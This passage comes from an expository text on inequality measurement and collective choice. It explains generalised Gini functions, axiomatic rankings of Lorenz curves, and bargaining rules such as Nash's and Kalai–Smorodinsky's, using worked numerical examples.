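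For four people, the mean minus the fourth-order deviation is a generalised Gini function with weights of 41, 103, 153 and 215, each over 512, from richest to poorest. Transferring 1 unit to the person one rank below therefore raises welfare by 62/512 at the top, 50/512 in the middle and 62/512 at the bottom. With δ = 3, the gains are 6/64, 12/64 and 18/64, so a transfer between the two poorest people raises welfare three times as much as one between the two richest.

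Attention to the top of the distribution can be useful for describing wealth. Using data from the World Inequality Database, Han and colleagues found that the ordinary Gini coefficients of household wealth in China, Canada and the United Kingdom were close from 2010, but the richest 1% and the richest 10% held larger shares in China than in the other two countries. The tenth-order coefficient reflects this difference. China's rises above Canada's and the United Kingdom's and approaches that of the United States.

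Han and colleagues present the higher-order coefficients as a complement to the ordinary coefficient. Their symmetry axiom is harder to accept as a basis for a welfare function. A planner who dislikes inequality out of concern for the worst off has no reason to care as much about the gap between a millionaire and a billionaire as about the gap between the two poorest people.

### Ranking Lorenz curves

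Rolf Aaberge applied axioms directly to rankings of Lorenz curves. *Axiomatic characterization of the Gini coefficient and Lorenz curve orderings* (Aaberge 2001) gives two sets of axioms and identifies the Gini coefficient as the index that satisfies both. Both sets require the planner to have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of Lorenz curves and to consider a curve at least as good as any curve that lies nowhere above it. The sets differ in how they combine curves. *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings* (Aaberge 1993) gives an earlier version of the theory.

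Suppose the poorest half of the population has 10% of all income in one country and 30% in another, with equal incomes within each half. One way to mix the two Lorenz curves is to average the income shares at each population share. The poorest third has 6.7% of income in the first country and 20% in the second, so it has 13.3% in the mixture. The other way is to average the population shares at each income share. The poorest 50% have a tenth of all income in the first country and the poorest 16.7% have a tenth in the second, so the poorest third has a tenth in this mixture.

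Under Aaberge's independence axiom, averaging the heights of two Lorenz curves with those of the same third curve, in the same proportions, should not reverse their ranking. Suppose two countries levy the same proportional tax and return the revenue in the same pattern of shares, with transfers no more progressive than equal payments. The axiom implies that this reform leaves the ranking of their Lorenz curves unchanged. For example, a 30% tax returned in equal payments turns incomes of (10, 4, 1) into (8.5, 4.3, 2.2), and the new Lorenz curve is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the diagonal.

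The dual independence axiom imposes the same condition on averages of population shares. Aaberge interprets it as a condition on merging each population with the same other population, across matching income shares.

Suppose the poorest fraction a of a society shares a fraction s of total income equally, and everyone else shares the rest equally. Under independence, the planner's score is linear in s when a is fixed, and under dual independence it is linear in a when s is fixed. The Gini index of this society is a − s, which is linear in both.

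Aaberge argued for the general result in two steps. First, independence was supposed to give a score that weights each income share by its owner's rank, with continuous weights. Dual independence was supposed to give a score of the form ∫q(L(u))du, where L(u) is the income share of the poorest fraction u and the weights depend on income shares instead of ranks. He then applied both scores to a society in which a fraction a has nothing and everybody else has the same income. The dual score is 1 − a, and the rank-weighted score is the combined weight of the richest fraction 1 − a, divided by 1 − a. If the two scores are equal, that combined weight is (1 − a)², which is the Gini function's f(p) = p² with p = 1 − a.

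The argument has a gap, because two scores that rank curves the same way need not be equal. One could be any increasing function of the other. The theorems behind the first step also turned out to be false as stated.

### Weights that grow without limit

Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, gives a counterexample to each of the two theorems. The counterexample for independence scores a Lorenz curve by weighting each person in proportion to 1/√u, where u is the person's position as a fraction of the population, counting from the poorest. The weight grows without limit towards the poorest person, but the score is always finite and the ranking satisfies all the axioms. Under Aaberge's theorem, the weight function would be continuous on the whole interval from 0 to 1, and therefore bounded.

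No bounded weights can produce the same ranking. If a perfectly equal society takes everything from a small fraction ε of its population and divides it equally among the others, the score falls by 2(√ε − ε)/(1 − ε), which is about 0.18 when ε is 1% and about 0.02 when ε is 0.01%. The loss shrinks only about tenfold when ε shrinks a hundredfold. With bounded weights, the loss can never exceed some fixed multiple of ε.

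For any finite group, this ranking comes from an ordinary generalised Gini function. The function belongs to the illfare series in which the i-th poorest person has a weight proportional to √i − √(i − 1). For three people, the weights are 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18, from poorest to richest. The theorem fails only for Lorenz curves of a continuous population, where the poorest person has no smallest possible position.

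The counterexample for dual independence has the same problem at the top of the distribution. Its score is the average of 1/√(1 − L(u)), a weight that grows without limit as the income share L(u) approaches 1. If the richest 0.01% of an otherwise equal population has 1% of all income, the score falls from 2 to 1.82, although the Lorenz curve barely moves from the diagonal.

Neither ranking satisfies both independence axioms, so the counterexamples did not refute the result about the Gini coefficient. Wei first repaired the proof with an extra axiom, which limits how much a small departure from perfect equality can reduce welfare. He later found this axiom "very ad hoc", and it turned out to be unnecessary. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (Wei, October 2026) proves that if a planner's ranking of Lorenz curves satisfies both independence axioms, completeness, transitivity, continuity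 and dominance, and the planner is not indifferent between all curves, then the ranking must order the curves by the area beneath them, which is the Gini ordering.

A family of failed counterexamples shows how the two axioms work together. Score each curve by

U(L) = ∫ u^(−p) L(u) du, with 1 ≤ p < 2

The weight u^(−p) has an infinite total, but the score is finite because L(u) never exceeds u. The case p = 3/2 gives the same ranking as the weights 1/√u. Every member of the family satisfies independence and the other basic axioms.

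The Lorenz curve can be described by F(t), the fraction of the population, counted from the poorest, that together has a share t of total income. The score is then the average of H(F(t)) over all t, where H(x) is the total weight between x and 1. Dual independence concerns averages of F, so it requires indifference curves to be straight when the planner varies F. For these weights, H is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere). If F changes by r in one place and by s in another, the score is therefore strictly convex in r and s together and cannot stay constant along any straight line. The indifference curves are bent, which violates dual independence. The axiom holds only if H is a straight line, which requires every position u to have the same weight. The score is then the area under the Lorenz curve.

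The full proof must cover rankings that may not come from a weighted integral. Wei starts with two scores for the same ranking, one that preserves averages of the curves' heights and one that preserves averages of population shares, and compares them on curves close to perfect equality. Because the two scores must rank these curves the same way, only three candidates remain: the area under the curve, its slope at the poorest end and its slope at the richest end. The slopes are the lowest and highest incomes as multiples of the mean. Continuity excludes both, since a tiny change in a Lorenz curve can greatly change its slope at an end point. A planner who gave up continuity could therefore accept both kinds of independence and judge inequality only by the poorest person's income relative to the mean.

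All of these theorems are about rankings of relative distributions. The Lorenz curves of (10, 4, 1) and (20, 8, 2) are identical, so the axioms cannot make the second better than the first. To measure welfare, Aaberge multiplies the mean by 1 minus the inequality index, which for the Gini index means setting λ to 1 in Ben Porath and Gilboa's formula. Every positive λ gives the same ranking of distributions with equal means, so the Lorenz axioms do not determine how much average income a planner should give up to reduce inequality.

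## What an inequality-averse rule may choose from a feasible set

The axioms so far only concern how to rank distributions. To study how a group chooses among those it can reach, economists use a model that John Nash introduced in 1950 to analyse bargaining.

### Feasible sets and gains

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates the model with the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over the candidate's tariffs. The economist lists every agreement they could reach, works out the utility each agreement gives each side, and keeps only the utility vectors. The vector that results if the talks fail is the disagreement point. Subtracting it from every vector turns utilities into gains and moves the disagreement point to (0, 0). Two negotiations with the same vectors then count as the same problem, even if their subjects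 are very different, and some critics object to this.

The gains that the group can reach make up the feasible set. Economists usually assume that it has three properties:

- It is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own boundary, so nobody can gain without limit.
- It is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A couple who disagree about going to the park or the cinema could toss a coin, and each would value the toss at the average of the two utilities.
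- It is comprehensive, meaning that if it contains a vector, it also contains every smaller vector without negative entries. People can always throw gains away.

Suppose two people divide 12 hours of a tutor's time. The first gains 1 unit of utility per hour and the second gains half a unit, and both gain nothing if they fail to agree. The feasible set contains every non-negative utility vector (u₁, u₂) with u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 12, where u₁ is the first person's utility, whether that person is better or worse off than the second. The efficient vectors, from which neither person can gain unless the other loses, form the line segment from (12, 0) to (0, 6).

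### What different rules choose

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the gains, so it gives all 12 hours to the first person and picks (12, 0). The egalitarian rule picks the largest equal gains, (4, 4), which takes 4 hours for the first person and 8 for the second. The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains. If the second person gains t, the product is t(12 − 2t), which is highest at t = 3. The rule therefore picks (6, 3) and gives each person 6 hours.

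The utilitarian and egalitarian rules need a common unit of utility. If the first person's utility were recorded in units twice as large, the feasible set would become u₁ + u₂ ≤ 6. The egalitarian rule would then pick (3, 3), which means 6 hours each instead of 4 and 8. The Nash rule would also pick (3, 3), which is the same division of hours it chose before.

A fourth rule, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain. The two people could gain at most 12 and 6, so the rule gives each of them half of their maximum and also picks (6, 3).

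### When choices reveal a ranking

If a rule maximises a known function, its choices follow from a ranking. Recovering a ranking from a rule's choices is harder, and the main tool for it is Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, if a rule picks x from a feasible set, it also picks x from any feasible subset that contains x.

Suppose the tutor refuses to spend more than 6 hours with the first person, so u₁ cannot exceed 6. The smaller feasible set still contains (6, 3), and the Nash rule picks it again. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switches from (6, 3) to (4, 4), because the first person's largest possible gain has fallen from 12 to 6. Both sets contain both points, so no ranking with a single best element in each set can explain the Kalai–Smorodinsky choices.

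Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, studied rules that pick exactly one vector from every compact convex set. They proved that such a rule satisfies IIA if and only if there is a relation between vectors under which the rule always picks the unique best element of the set.

To see why IIA is enough, say that x is revealed preferred to y if the rule picks x from some set that contains y. The choice from any set is then revealed preferred to everything in it. The argument could fail only if the rule picks x from one set and a different vector y from another, and both sets contain x and y. The intersection of the two sets is then a feasible set that contains x and y. IIA requires the rule to pick both x and y from it, which is impossible because the rule picks only one vector.

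Nash defended IIA by arguing that people who can agree on x from a large set should find it easier to agree on x from part of it, because, as Peters and Wakker explain, x then has to be better than fewer alternatives. The argument makes sense if the group behaves like one person with settled preferences. But Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, doubts that the axiom is a compelling requirement for a fair arbitrator. In the tutoring example, an arbitrator might think that the first person's claim depends partly on how much he or she could have gained, which the tutor's refusal changes.

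The relation that IIA yields can also contain cycles. The strong axiom of revealed preference rules out any cycle in which x is chosen over y, y over z and so on, back to x. One of Peters and Wakker's three-person rules is efficient and satisfies IIA, yet it picks (2, 1, 1) over (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2) over (1, 2, 1), and (1, 2, 1) over (2, 1, 1).

With two people, an efficient rule that satisfies IIA cannot have a cycle of three, but it can have a cycle of four. Peters and Wakker rule out the longer cycles by assuming Pareto continuity, which means that the choice changes only slightly when both the feasible set and its efficient vectors change only slightly. With three or more people, cycles are possible even under full continuity, which means that the choice changes only slightly whenever the feasible set does, so the strong axiom must be assumed separately.

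### The Lorenz–Pareto frontier

Neither IIA nor the strong axiom involves any concern for inequality. Ok (1998), in *Inequality Averse Collective Choice*, added this concern by requiring an inequality-averse rule to choose only from the Lorenz–Pareto frontier of the feasible set. The frontier consists of the efficient vectors that no other feasible vector dominates in the generalised Lorenz sense. One vector dominates another in this sense if it gives the k worst-off people at least as much in total for every k, and more for some k.

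| Vector | Worst-off person's gain | Total gain | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0), the utilitarian choice | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| (6, 3), the Nash choice | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| (4, 4), the egalitarian choice | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| (2, 5) | 2 | 7 | No |
| (0, 6) | 0 | 6 | No |

Moving along the efficient line from (4, 4) towards (12, 0) raises the total but lowers the worst-off person's gain, so no vector on this stretch dominates another. Moving from (4, 4) towards (0, 6) lowers both the total and the worst-off person's gain, so (4, 4) dominates every other vector on that stretch. The frontier therefore consists of the efficient vectors from (4, 4) to (12, 0). An inequality-averse rule can give the larger gain to the first person, who benefits more from each hour, but not to the second.

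In this example, two thirds of the efficient line lies on the frontier. In a working paper with the same title, Ok (1996) described the frontier as "usually quite large", but it can also be a single point. If both people gained 1 unit per hour, the feasible set would be u₁ + u₂ ≤ 12, and (6, 6) would dominate every other vector. Every efficient vector in this set has a total of 12, so a utilitarian who broke the tie in favour of (12, 0) would choose a point off the frontier.

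For two people, the Nash rule always chooses a point on the frontier if both can gain something. If the worse-off person gains m and the total gain is T, the product of the gains is m(T − m), which rises with T, and also rises with m until the two gains are equal. A vector that dominates the Nash choice would therefore have a larger product, which is impossible because the Nash rule maximises the product.

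The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can choose a point that is not on the generalised Lorenz frontier. In an example of Mariotti's, scaled up here by a factor of 8, the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 8), (5, 8) and (9, 0). The rule chooses about (6.2, 5.5), which is Pareto efficient, but (6, 6) is also feasible and has both a larger minimum and a larger total.

Mariotti proves a stronger result about the Nash rule. For two people, it is the only rule that is unaffected by changes in the units of their utilities and never picks a vector when another feasible one would give both people more, possibly after they swap places. The first requirement suits an arbitrator who does not know how the units compare. An arbitrator who can compare utilities has less reason to use the Nash rule, since the whole frontier is then available.

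The frontier depends on the point from which one measures gains. Suppose the first person could have gained 3 units without any agreement. Measured from there, (6, 3) gives gains of 3 each, while (4, 4) gives gains of 1 and 4. Since (4, 4) now has a smaller total than (6, 3), 5 against 6, and a smaller minimum, 1 against 3, it is no longer on the frontier. Mariotti, in *Inequality aversion, impartiality and utilitarianism*, finds that choices satisfying the Lorenz criterion from every starting point must be utilitarian. In the tutoring example only (12, 0) qualifies, because for each other vector there is a starting point that eliminates it.

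### Indifferent or unable to compare

An arbitrator who accepts only the Lorenz criterion might pick the whole frontier and let the two people choose from it. Testing whether such a rule follows from a ranking requires a version of IIA for rules that may pick several vectors. This version, often called Arrow's axiom, says that if a feasible set shrinks but keeps some of the vectors picked from it, the rule must pick exactly those vectors from the smaller set.

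The rule that picks the whole frontier violates Arrow's axiom. Suppose a new method of tutoring makes (5, 5) feasible, along with its mixtures with the old vectors. The frontier of the enlarged set still includes (12, 0), which has the largest total, but no longer includes (4, 4), which (5, 5) eliminates. Arrow's axiom therefore requires the rule to pick (12, 0) and not (4, 4) from the original set, but it picks both.

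The rule fails because it picks vectors that it cannot compare. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) treats a choice of two vectors as indifference between them, which is right if the choices come from a complete ranking. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) considers the other possibility, that a and b are both chosen because they are not comparable. If a new option c is better than a but not comparable with b, it is reasonable to pick b and c and drop a. This is what happened with a = (4, 4), b = (12, 0) and c = (5, 5).

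Rules that come from a complete ranking with ties avoid this problem. For them, the counterpart of the strong axiom is what Wakker (1989) calls congruency, which allows a chain of choices to return to its starting point only if every step is a tie.

### Ok's theorem

The main theorem of *Inequality averse collective choice* concerns compact, convex and comprehensive feasible sets. It states that if a choice function always selects from the Lorenz–Pareto frontier and satisfies the strong axiom and Pareto continuity, then it maximises a strictly increasing, strictly Schur-concave and upper semicontinuous welfare function.

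Under the strong axiom, no chain of choices returns to its start, so placing x above y whenever a chain leads from x to y gives a consistent ranking.

The frontier condition determines how the ranking responds to gains and transfers. The vectors (10, 2) and (8, 4) differ by a transfer of 2 units. The smallest feasible set containing both is the line between them and everything below it. On that line the total is always 12 and the worse-off person has most at (8, 4), so (8, 4) is the only vector on the frontier. The rule must pick it, so the function must score it above (10, 2). The same argument applies to any transfer that narrows a gap between two people without reversing who is better off, and to any gain to one person that takes nothing from anyone else.

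Schur-concavity also requires that the score stay the same when people swap places, which the three conditions do not guarantee. Suppose a planner scores vectors by their equal-equivalents, using the sum of square roots when the first person is better off and the sum of cube roots when the second is. The planner scores (64, 0) at 16 and (0, 64) at 8. No rule that stays on the frontier picks either vector when both are available, because a convex set that contains them also contains (32, 32). The planner's rule still never leaves the frontier, has no cycles and responds continuously to changes in the feasible set. To exclude it, one must also require anonymity, meaning that if two people swap places throughout the feasible set, they swap places in the choice.

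Continuity allows a numerical function to represent the ranking, but it must be strong enough to exclude leximin, which puts the worst-off person first. Leximin picks one vector from every convex feasible set, stays on the frontier and has no cycles. For two people it also satisfies Pareto continuity as Peters and Wakker define it. But no numerical function represents it. For each level of the worse-off person, the function would need an interval of scores to rank the better-off person's possible levels, and that interval would have to lie entirely below the interval for any higher level of the worse-off person. This would require uncountably many disjoint intervals, which the real line cannot contain.

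The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition, such as the full continuity that Peters and Wakker use for their own representation theorem. Leximin fails this condition. Suppose the efficient line runs from (6, 3) to (12, 2.9) in one feasible set, from (6, 3) to (12, 2.99) in the next, and so on, approaching a flat line. Leximin picks (6, 3) from each of these sets, but when the line is flat and (12, 3) is feasible, it picks (12, 3).

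Upper semicontinuity means that if a sequence of vectors approaches x, then x scores at least as high as the limit of their scores. An upper semicontinuous function may jump, but it still reaches a maximum on every compact feasible set.

The theorem does not require the function to be linear in ranked levels. The sum of square roots, for example, is strictly increasing and strictly Schur-concave, and it picks (8, 2) in the tutoring example. A generalised Gini function can also fail to pick a single vector. With weights of 1/3 on the better off and 2/3 on the worse off, every vector on the line segment from (4, 4) to (12, 0) scores 4. The theorem covers only rules that pick one vector from each set, so it does not apply to a rule that accepts all of these.

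### Feasible sets with gaps

The assumption that the feasible set is convex depends on lotteries. If people refuse to settle a matter by lottery, or do not value a lottery at its expected utility, the set may not be convex. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, trace the point to a 1960 paper by Bishop about two firms with unequal costs, whose feasible set can be non-convex if they are not allowed to pay each other.

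When feasible sets need not be convex, a rule that picks one vector almost has to be egalitarian. Suppose the tutor offers only fixed timetables, so the feasible set consists of (6, 3), (4, 4) and everything below either of them, and the rule picks (6, 3). Now suppose the tutor adds a third timetable that gives (3, 6). The set is now symmetric, so a rule that treats the two people alike and picks a single vector must give them equal gains. If the rule is also efficient, it picks (4, 4). IIA then requires it to pick (4, 4) from the original set too, which contradicts the first choice. Mariotti proves in *Fair Bargains* that symmetry, efficiency and IIA lead to egalitarian choices when the rule must cover non-convex sets.

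Efficiency also conflicts with continuity. *Revealed group preferences on non-convex choice problems* (Ok and Zhou, 1999) shows that no continuous choice function picks only efficient vectors from all compact and comprehensive sets. The conflict appears in a feasible set with two corners, one fixed at (6, 3) and the other moving gradually from (5, 2) through (4, 4) to (7, 4). At the start the moving corner is worse for both people, so the rule must pick (6, 3). At the end it is better for both, so the rule must pick the moving corner. In between, the only efficient vectors are the corners, and they are never close together, so the choice must jump at some point. *Collective choice functions on non-convex problems* (2000) adds that any discontinuous choice function that is rational and at least weakly efficient must treat people unequally.

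These difficulties are much less serious if a rule may pick several vectors, since it can accept both corners at the point where the choice would jump. Ok and Zhou show that such a rule maximises a continuous, strictly increasing and quasiconcave function if and only if it satisfies four conditions: efficiency, Arrow's axiom, a weak postulate about compromises, and upper hemicontinuity, which requires the limit of chosen vectors to be among the choices from the limit set. A quasiconcave function never gives a mixture of two vectors a lower value than both of them.

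An anonymous, quasiconcave function has some aversion to inequality. A Pigou–Dalton transfer gives a weighted average of a vector and a reordering of it with the same score, so the transfer cannot lower the score, though it may leave it unchanged. For example, the plain sum satisfies all of Ok and Zhou's conditions, but when u₁ + u₂ ≤ 12 it is maximised at both (12, 0) and (6, 6).

Xu and Yoshihara report a pairwise test of whether a rule follows from a complete and transitive ranking. The test applies to efficient rules that always give everyone a positive gain. It compares a rule's choice from the smallest comprehensive set containing two vectors with its choices from larger sets that contain both. If the rule chooses one of the two from a larger set, it must also choose that vector from the smallest set. If it chooses both from the smallest set, it must choose both or neither from any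 larger set. Under the second requirement, a joint choice counts as a tie, so the rule that picks the whole Lorenz–Pareto frontier would fail it.

Generalised Gini functions with positive weights are continuous, strictly increasing and quasiconcave, so the rules that maximise them belong to Ok and Zhou's class. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (*Generalized Ginis and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions*, 1994) had already singled out the generalised Gini rules for three or more people by adding a linear invariance axiom to some standard conditions.

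## Choice rules that maximise a generalised Gini function

A group can turn a generalised Gini function into a choice rule by always picking the feasible vectors with the highest score. If several vectors tie, the rule picks all of them.

### Equality up to a threshold

In the tutoring example, two people divide 12 hours of a tutor's time. A unit of utility costs the first person 1 hour. Let it cost the second person t hours, where t is above 1, so that the feasible set is

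u₁ + t·u₂ ≤ 12

Start from the equal vector, in which each person gains 12/(1 + t). Taking 1 unit from the second person frees t hours, which give the first person t units. With weight a₁ on the better-off person and a₂ on the worse-off, the score changes by

a₁t − a₂

This is positive if t is above a₂/a₁, and it is the same for every further unit because the weights depend on who is ahead, not by how much. So if the first unit is worth moving, every other unit is too, until the second person has nothing.

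The rule therefore picks the equal vector if t is below a₂/a₁ and gives the first person all 12 hours if t is above it. When t equals a₂/a₁, every vector on the segment joining these two has the same score, and the rule picks them all. It never puts the second person ahead, because each extra unit for the second person would take more than 1 unit from the first, who would then be the worse off.

With the Gini weights of 1/4 and 3/4 the threshold is 3.

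| Hours per unit for the second person | Gini rule | Nash rule | Egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (4, 4) |
| 2.9 | (3.08, 3.08) | (6, 2.07) | (3.08, 3.08) |
| 3 | Everything from (3, 3) to (12, 0) | (6, 2) | (3, 3) |
| 3.1 | (12, 0) | (6, 1.94) | (2.93, 2.93) |

The Gini rule chooses the same allocation as the egalitarian rule up to the threshold and the same allocation as the utilitarian rule beyond it. The Nash rule gives each person 6 hours at every value of t.

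These all-or-nothing choices occur because each person needs a fixed number of hours per unit of utility. If instead the second person needs u₂² hours to reach utility u₂, each extra unit takes more hours than the last. The equal vector is now (3, 3), but at that point further utility for the second person takes 6 hours per unit, which is above the threshold for a planner who accepts at most 3. The Gini rule picks (9.75, 1.5), because at 1.5 units the rate has fallen to 3 hours per unit. On curved sets like this one, the rule makes a single, intermediate choice.

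With three people, the rule can also favour a pair. Suppose a unit takes 1 hour for the first person, 2 for the second and 5 for the third. Giving someone a higher level than a person who needs fewer hours per unit never helps, since swapping their levels would keep the score and free some hours. The group can therefore use its hours to raise the first person alone, the first two together, or everybody together. With the Gini weights, 1 unit for the first person alone scores 1/9 and takes 1 hour. A unit for each of the first two scores 4/9 and takes 3 hours, and a unit for everybody scores 1 and takes 8 hours. The scores per hour are about 0.11, 0.15 and 0.125, so the rule puts all 12 hours into the pair and picks (4, 4, 0).

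A rule that gives the worst off five times the weight of the best off still leaves the third person with nothing. Larger weights on lower ranks increase the loss in social welfare from neglecting someone, but they do not guarantee anyone a minimum.

### Why ties are unavoidable

For two people, any weights with a₁ above zero produce a tie in the feasible set where t equals a₂/a₁. The tied vectors can be very different. For example, the Gini rule ties (3, 3) with (12, 0), and the choice between them matters a great deal to the second person.

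A tie-breaking convention would not remove the jump. If the rule picked only (3, 3) at t = 3, its choice would jump as t fell to 3, because it picks (12, 0) for t just above 3 and the feasible sets approach the one at t = 3. If it picked only (12, 0) at t = 3, its choice would jump as t rose to 3. A rule that picks both, and everything between them, satisfies upper hemicontinuity, the usual continuity condition for rules with several choices.

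An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but the jump also matters when t is close to the threshold. If the group revises its estimate of t from 2.9 to 3.1, the second person's share falls from almost 9 hours to none, whereas the Nash rule would give them 6 hours either way. Few groups can measure the benefit of tutoring to within a few per cent, so a group whose estimate is near the threshold should not put much trust in the Gini rule's allocation.

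### Computing the choice

Feasible sets are often defined by linear constraints, such as limits on hours or money. Maximising a linear function under linear constraints is a linear programme, which standard software can solve for very large problems. The generalised Gini score is linear only while people's rank order stays fixed, but it equals the smallest weighted sum over all assignments of the weights to people. One can therefore maximise a number z, subject to z being no larger than any of these sums. This requires one constraint for each assignment, and with ten people there are already 3,628,800 assignments.

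A much shorter programme uses the totals of the worst off. The score is b₁T₁ + … + bₙTₙ, where Tₖ is the total of the k worst-off people and no coefficient bₖ is negative. Each Tₖ can be found without sorting, because it is the largest value, over all levels r, of k times r minus the sum of the amounts by which people fall short of r. For (10, 4, 1) with k = 2 and r = 4, only the poorest person falls short, by 3, so the result is 8 − 3 = 5, which is T₂. No other r gives more, because each of the two worst-off people contributes r less their own shortfall, which is never more than their level, and anybody else's shortfall only reduces the result.

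The programme is then to maximise

Σₖ bₖ(k·rₖ − Σᵢ dᵢₖ), subject to dᵢₖ ≥ rₖ − uᵢ and dᵢₖ ≥ 0

together with the limits on the feasible set. Here dᵢₖ stands for person i's shortfall from the level rₖ. Because no bₖ is negative, the maximum makes every bracket as large as possible, which is Tₖ. If a lower rank had a smaller weight than the rank above it, some bₖ would be negative, and the programme could increase its total without limit by inflating the shortfalls. For 100 people it needs about 10,000 extra variables. Software usually returns only one solution, however, so a user who wants to know about ties has to look for them separately.

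Pardeshi and colleagues consider a decision-maker who tries to maximise Gini welfare over repeated rounds while learning how much each person benefits. In each round, the decision-maker uses the lottery that would be best if every benefit were at the top of its plausible range.

### Linear invariance

In 1994, Blackorby and colleagues added an axiom called linear invariance to the standard conditions. It concerns gains that one person receives whatever the group decides. If one person's utility rises by a constant in every feasible vector, without changing that person's rank, then the chosen vector must give that person the same increase and leave everyone else's utility unchanged.

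Suppose the only efficient vectors available to three people are (10, 4, 1) and (8, 5, 1). Their Gini scores are 27/9 and 28/9, so the Gini rule picks (8, 5, 1). Now suppose the first person will receive 2 extra units whatever the group decides. The vectors become (12, 4, 1) and (10, 5, 1), with scores of 29/9 and 30/9. The rule picks (10, 5, 1), which is its earlier choice plus the first person's 2 units.

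The Nash rule fails this test. It picks both original vectors because each has a product of 40. After the first person's extra gain, the products are 48 and 50, so the Nash rule picks only (10, 5, 1).

The Nash rule also violates weak linear invariance, which applies only when the same constant is added to everybody's utility. If all three people gain 1 unit, the vectors are (11, 5, 2) and (9, 6, 2), with products of 110 and 108, so the rule now picks only the first.

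Both axioms concern real gains. They do not follow from the arbitrariness of utility scales, since changing the zero of a person's scale would also move the disagreement point and leave gains unchanged. Accepting linear invariance means judging that a gain someone receives whichever option is chosen should not affect the choice unless it changes who is ahead of whom. People who reject comonotonic additivity because it ignores the size of gaps will also reject linear invariance.

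### From choices to weights

The following proof is a reconstruction, not Blackorby and colleagues' own argument. It follows the plan of a short proof about the Nash rule in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*. The proof uses linear invariance, efficiency, anonymity, continuity, Arrow's axiom and a condition on mixtures, and it allows non-convex feasible sets.

The first step is to recover a ranking from the choices. For any two vectors x and y, the smallest feasible set that contains both consists of x, y and everything below either. The vector x is ranked at least as good as y if the rule picks x from this set. Efficiency ensures the rule picks at least one of the two, so the ranking is complete.

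To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose that x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. The rule picks at least one of the three from the smallest feasible set that contains them all. If it picks z, Arrow's axiom requires its picks from the smallest set for y and z to be exactly its picks from the larger set that lie in the smaller one. It picks y from the smaller set, so it must also pick y from the larger one. In the same way, if it picks y from the larger set, it must also pick x. It therefore picks x in every case, and Arrow's axiom then requires it to pick x from the smallest set for x and z.

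Efficiency and continuity also ensure that the ranking is continuous and ranks an outcome higher when everyone gains, as in the version of Ok and Zhou's 1999 result given in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*.

Linear invariance then makes this ranking additive within a rank order. Take two vectors with the same rank order, such as (10, 4, 1) and (8, 5, 1), and add (6, 2, 1) to both, one person at a time and starting with the best off:

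1. After the best-off person's 6 units, the vectors are (16, 4, 1) and (14, 5, 1).
2. After the middle person's 2 units, they are (16, 6, 1) and (14, 7, 1).
3. After the worst-off person's 1 unit, they are (16, 6, 2) and (14, 7, 2).

Nobody changes rank at any step, so linear invariance preserves the ranking of the two vectors. (The shift applies to the efficient vectors, and the group can still throw gains away afterwards.) The same procedure works for any three vectors with a common rank order, which establishes comonotonic additivity. Weymark's proof then gives a weighted sum within each rank order, and efficiency rules out negative weights.

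Anonymity makes the weights the same for every ordering of the people. The smallest feasible set that contains all the reorderings of a vector is symmetric, so the rule must pick all the reorderings or none. Efficiency requires it to pick at least one, so all of them are equally good. Without anonymity, the weights could vary with the ordering, as they can in the rules that Ok and Zhou characterise in *The Choquet Bargaining Solutions*.

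It remains to show that lower ranks have at least as much weight as higher ones. Suppose the rule put a weight of 3/4 on the better-off of two people and 1/4 on the worse-off. From the set u₁ + u₂ ≤ 12 it would pick (12, 0) and (0, 12), which score 9, rather than (6, 6), which scores 6. The condition on mixtures excludes this, because a rule that picks two vectors from a convex set must also pick every mixture of them. The same argument applies to two people at neighbouring ranks in a larger group. If the higher rank had the larger weight, a vector and its copy with these two people swapped would both score more than any mixture of the two. Blackorby and colleagues exclude such weights in their definition of a generalised Gini by requiring the function to be quasiconcave.

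The Nash rule can be derived along similar lines. Its characteristic axiom is scale invariance, which requires that multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number throughout the feasible set multiplies that person's chosen utility by the same number. Multiplying a utility adds a constant to its logarithm, so scale invariance makes the ranking additive in logarithms, as *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* points out. This additivity holds whatever people's ranks are, so the weights depend on the person and not on rank. Under anonymity the weights are equal, and the Nash rule is then utilitarian in the logarithms of gains, since it maximises their sum, which is the same as maximising the product of the gains. Generalised Gini rules use the gains themselves and are additive only across gain vectors that rank people in the same order, so their weights can vary with rank.

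In *Inequality averse multi-utilitarian bargaining solutions*, Hinojosa, Mármol and Zarzuelo (2008) replace linear invariance with a weaker invariance axiom and characterise a larger class of rules that includes the generalised Ginis.

### Why two people need a weaker axiom

For two people, Blackorby and colleagues replace linear invariance with its weak form. The reason, which is again a reconstruction, is that two people have only one gap between them, so a ranking unaffected by common shifts and common changes of unit must be a rank-weighted sum, as it was for utilities on a common scale.

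Requiring invariance to common shifts alone would not be enough to single out the rules that maximise a generalised Gini function. The rule that maximises the Kolm–Pollak function −e^(−u₁) − e^(−u₂) satisfies weak linear invariance and all the other conditions in the reconstruction. With u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 12 it picks about (4.46, 3.77), and if every option gives both people 1 more unit, it picks (5.46, 4.77). But if all gains double, it picks (8.46, 7.77) instead of (8.92, 7.54), so it does not maximise a generalised Gini function. The standard conditions for two people must exclude this rule somehow, and the natural way is to require that doubling all gains doubles the choice.

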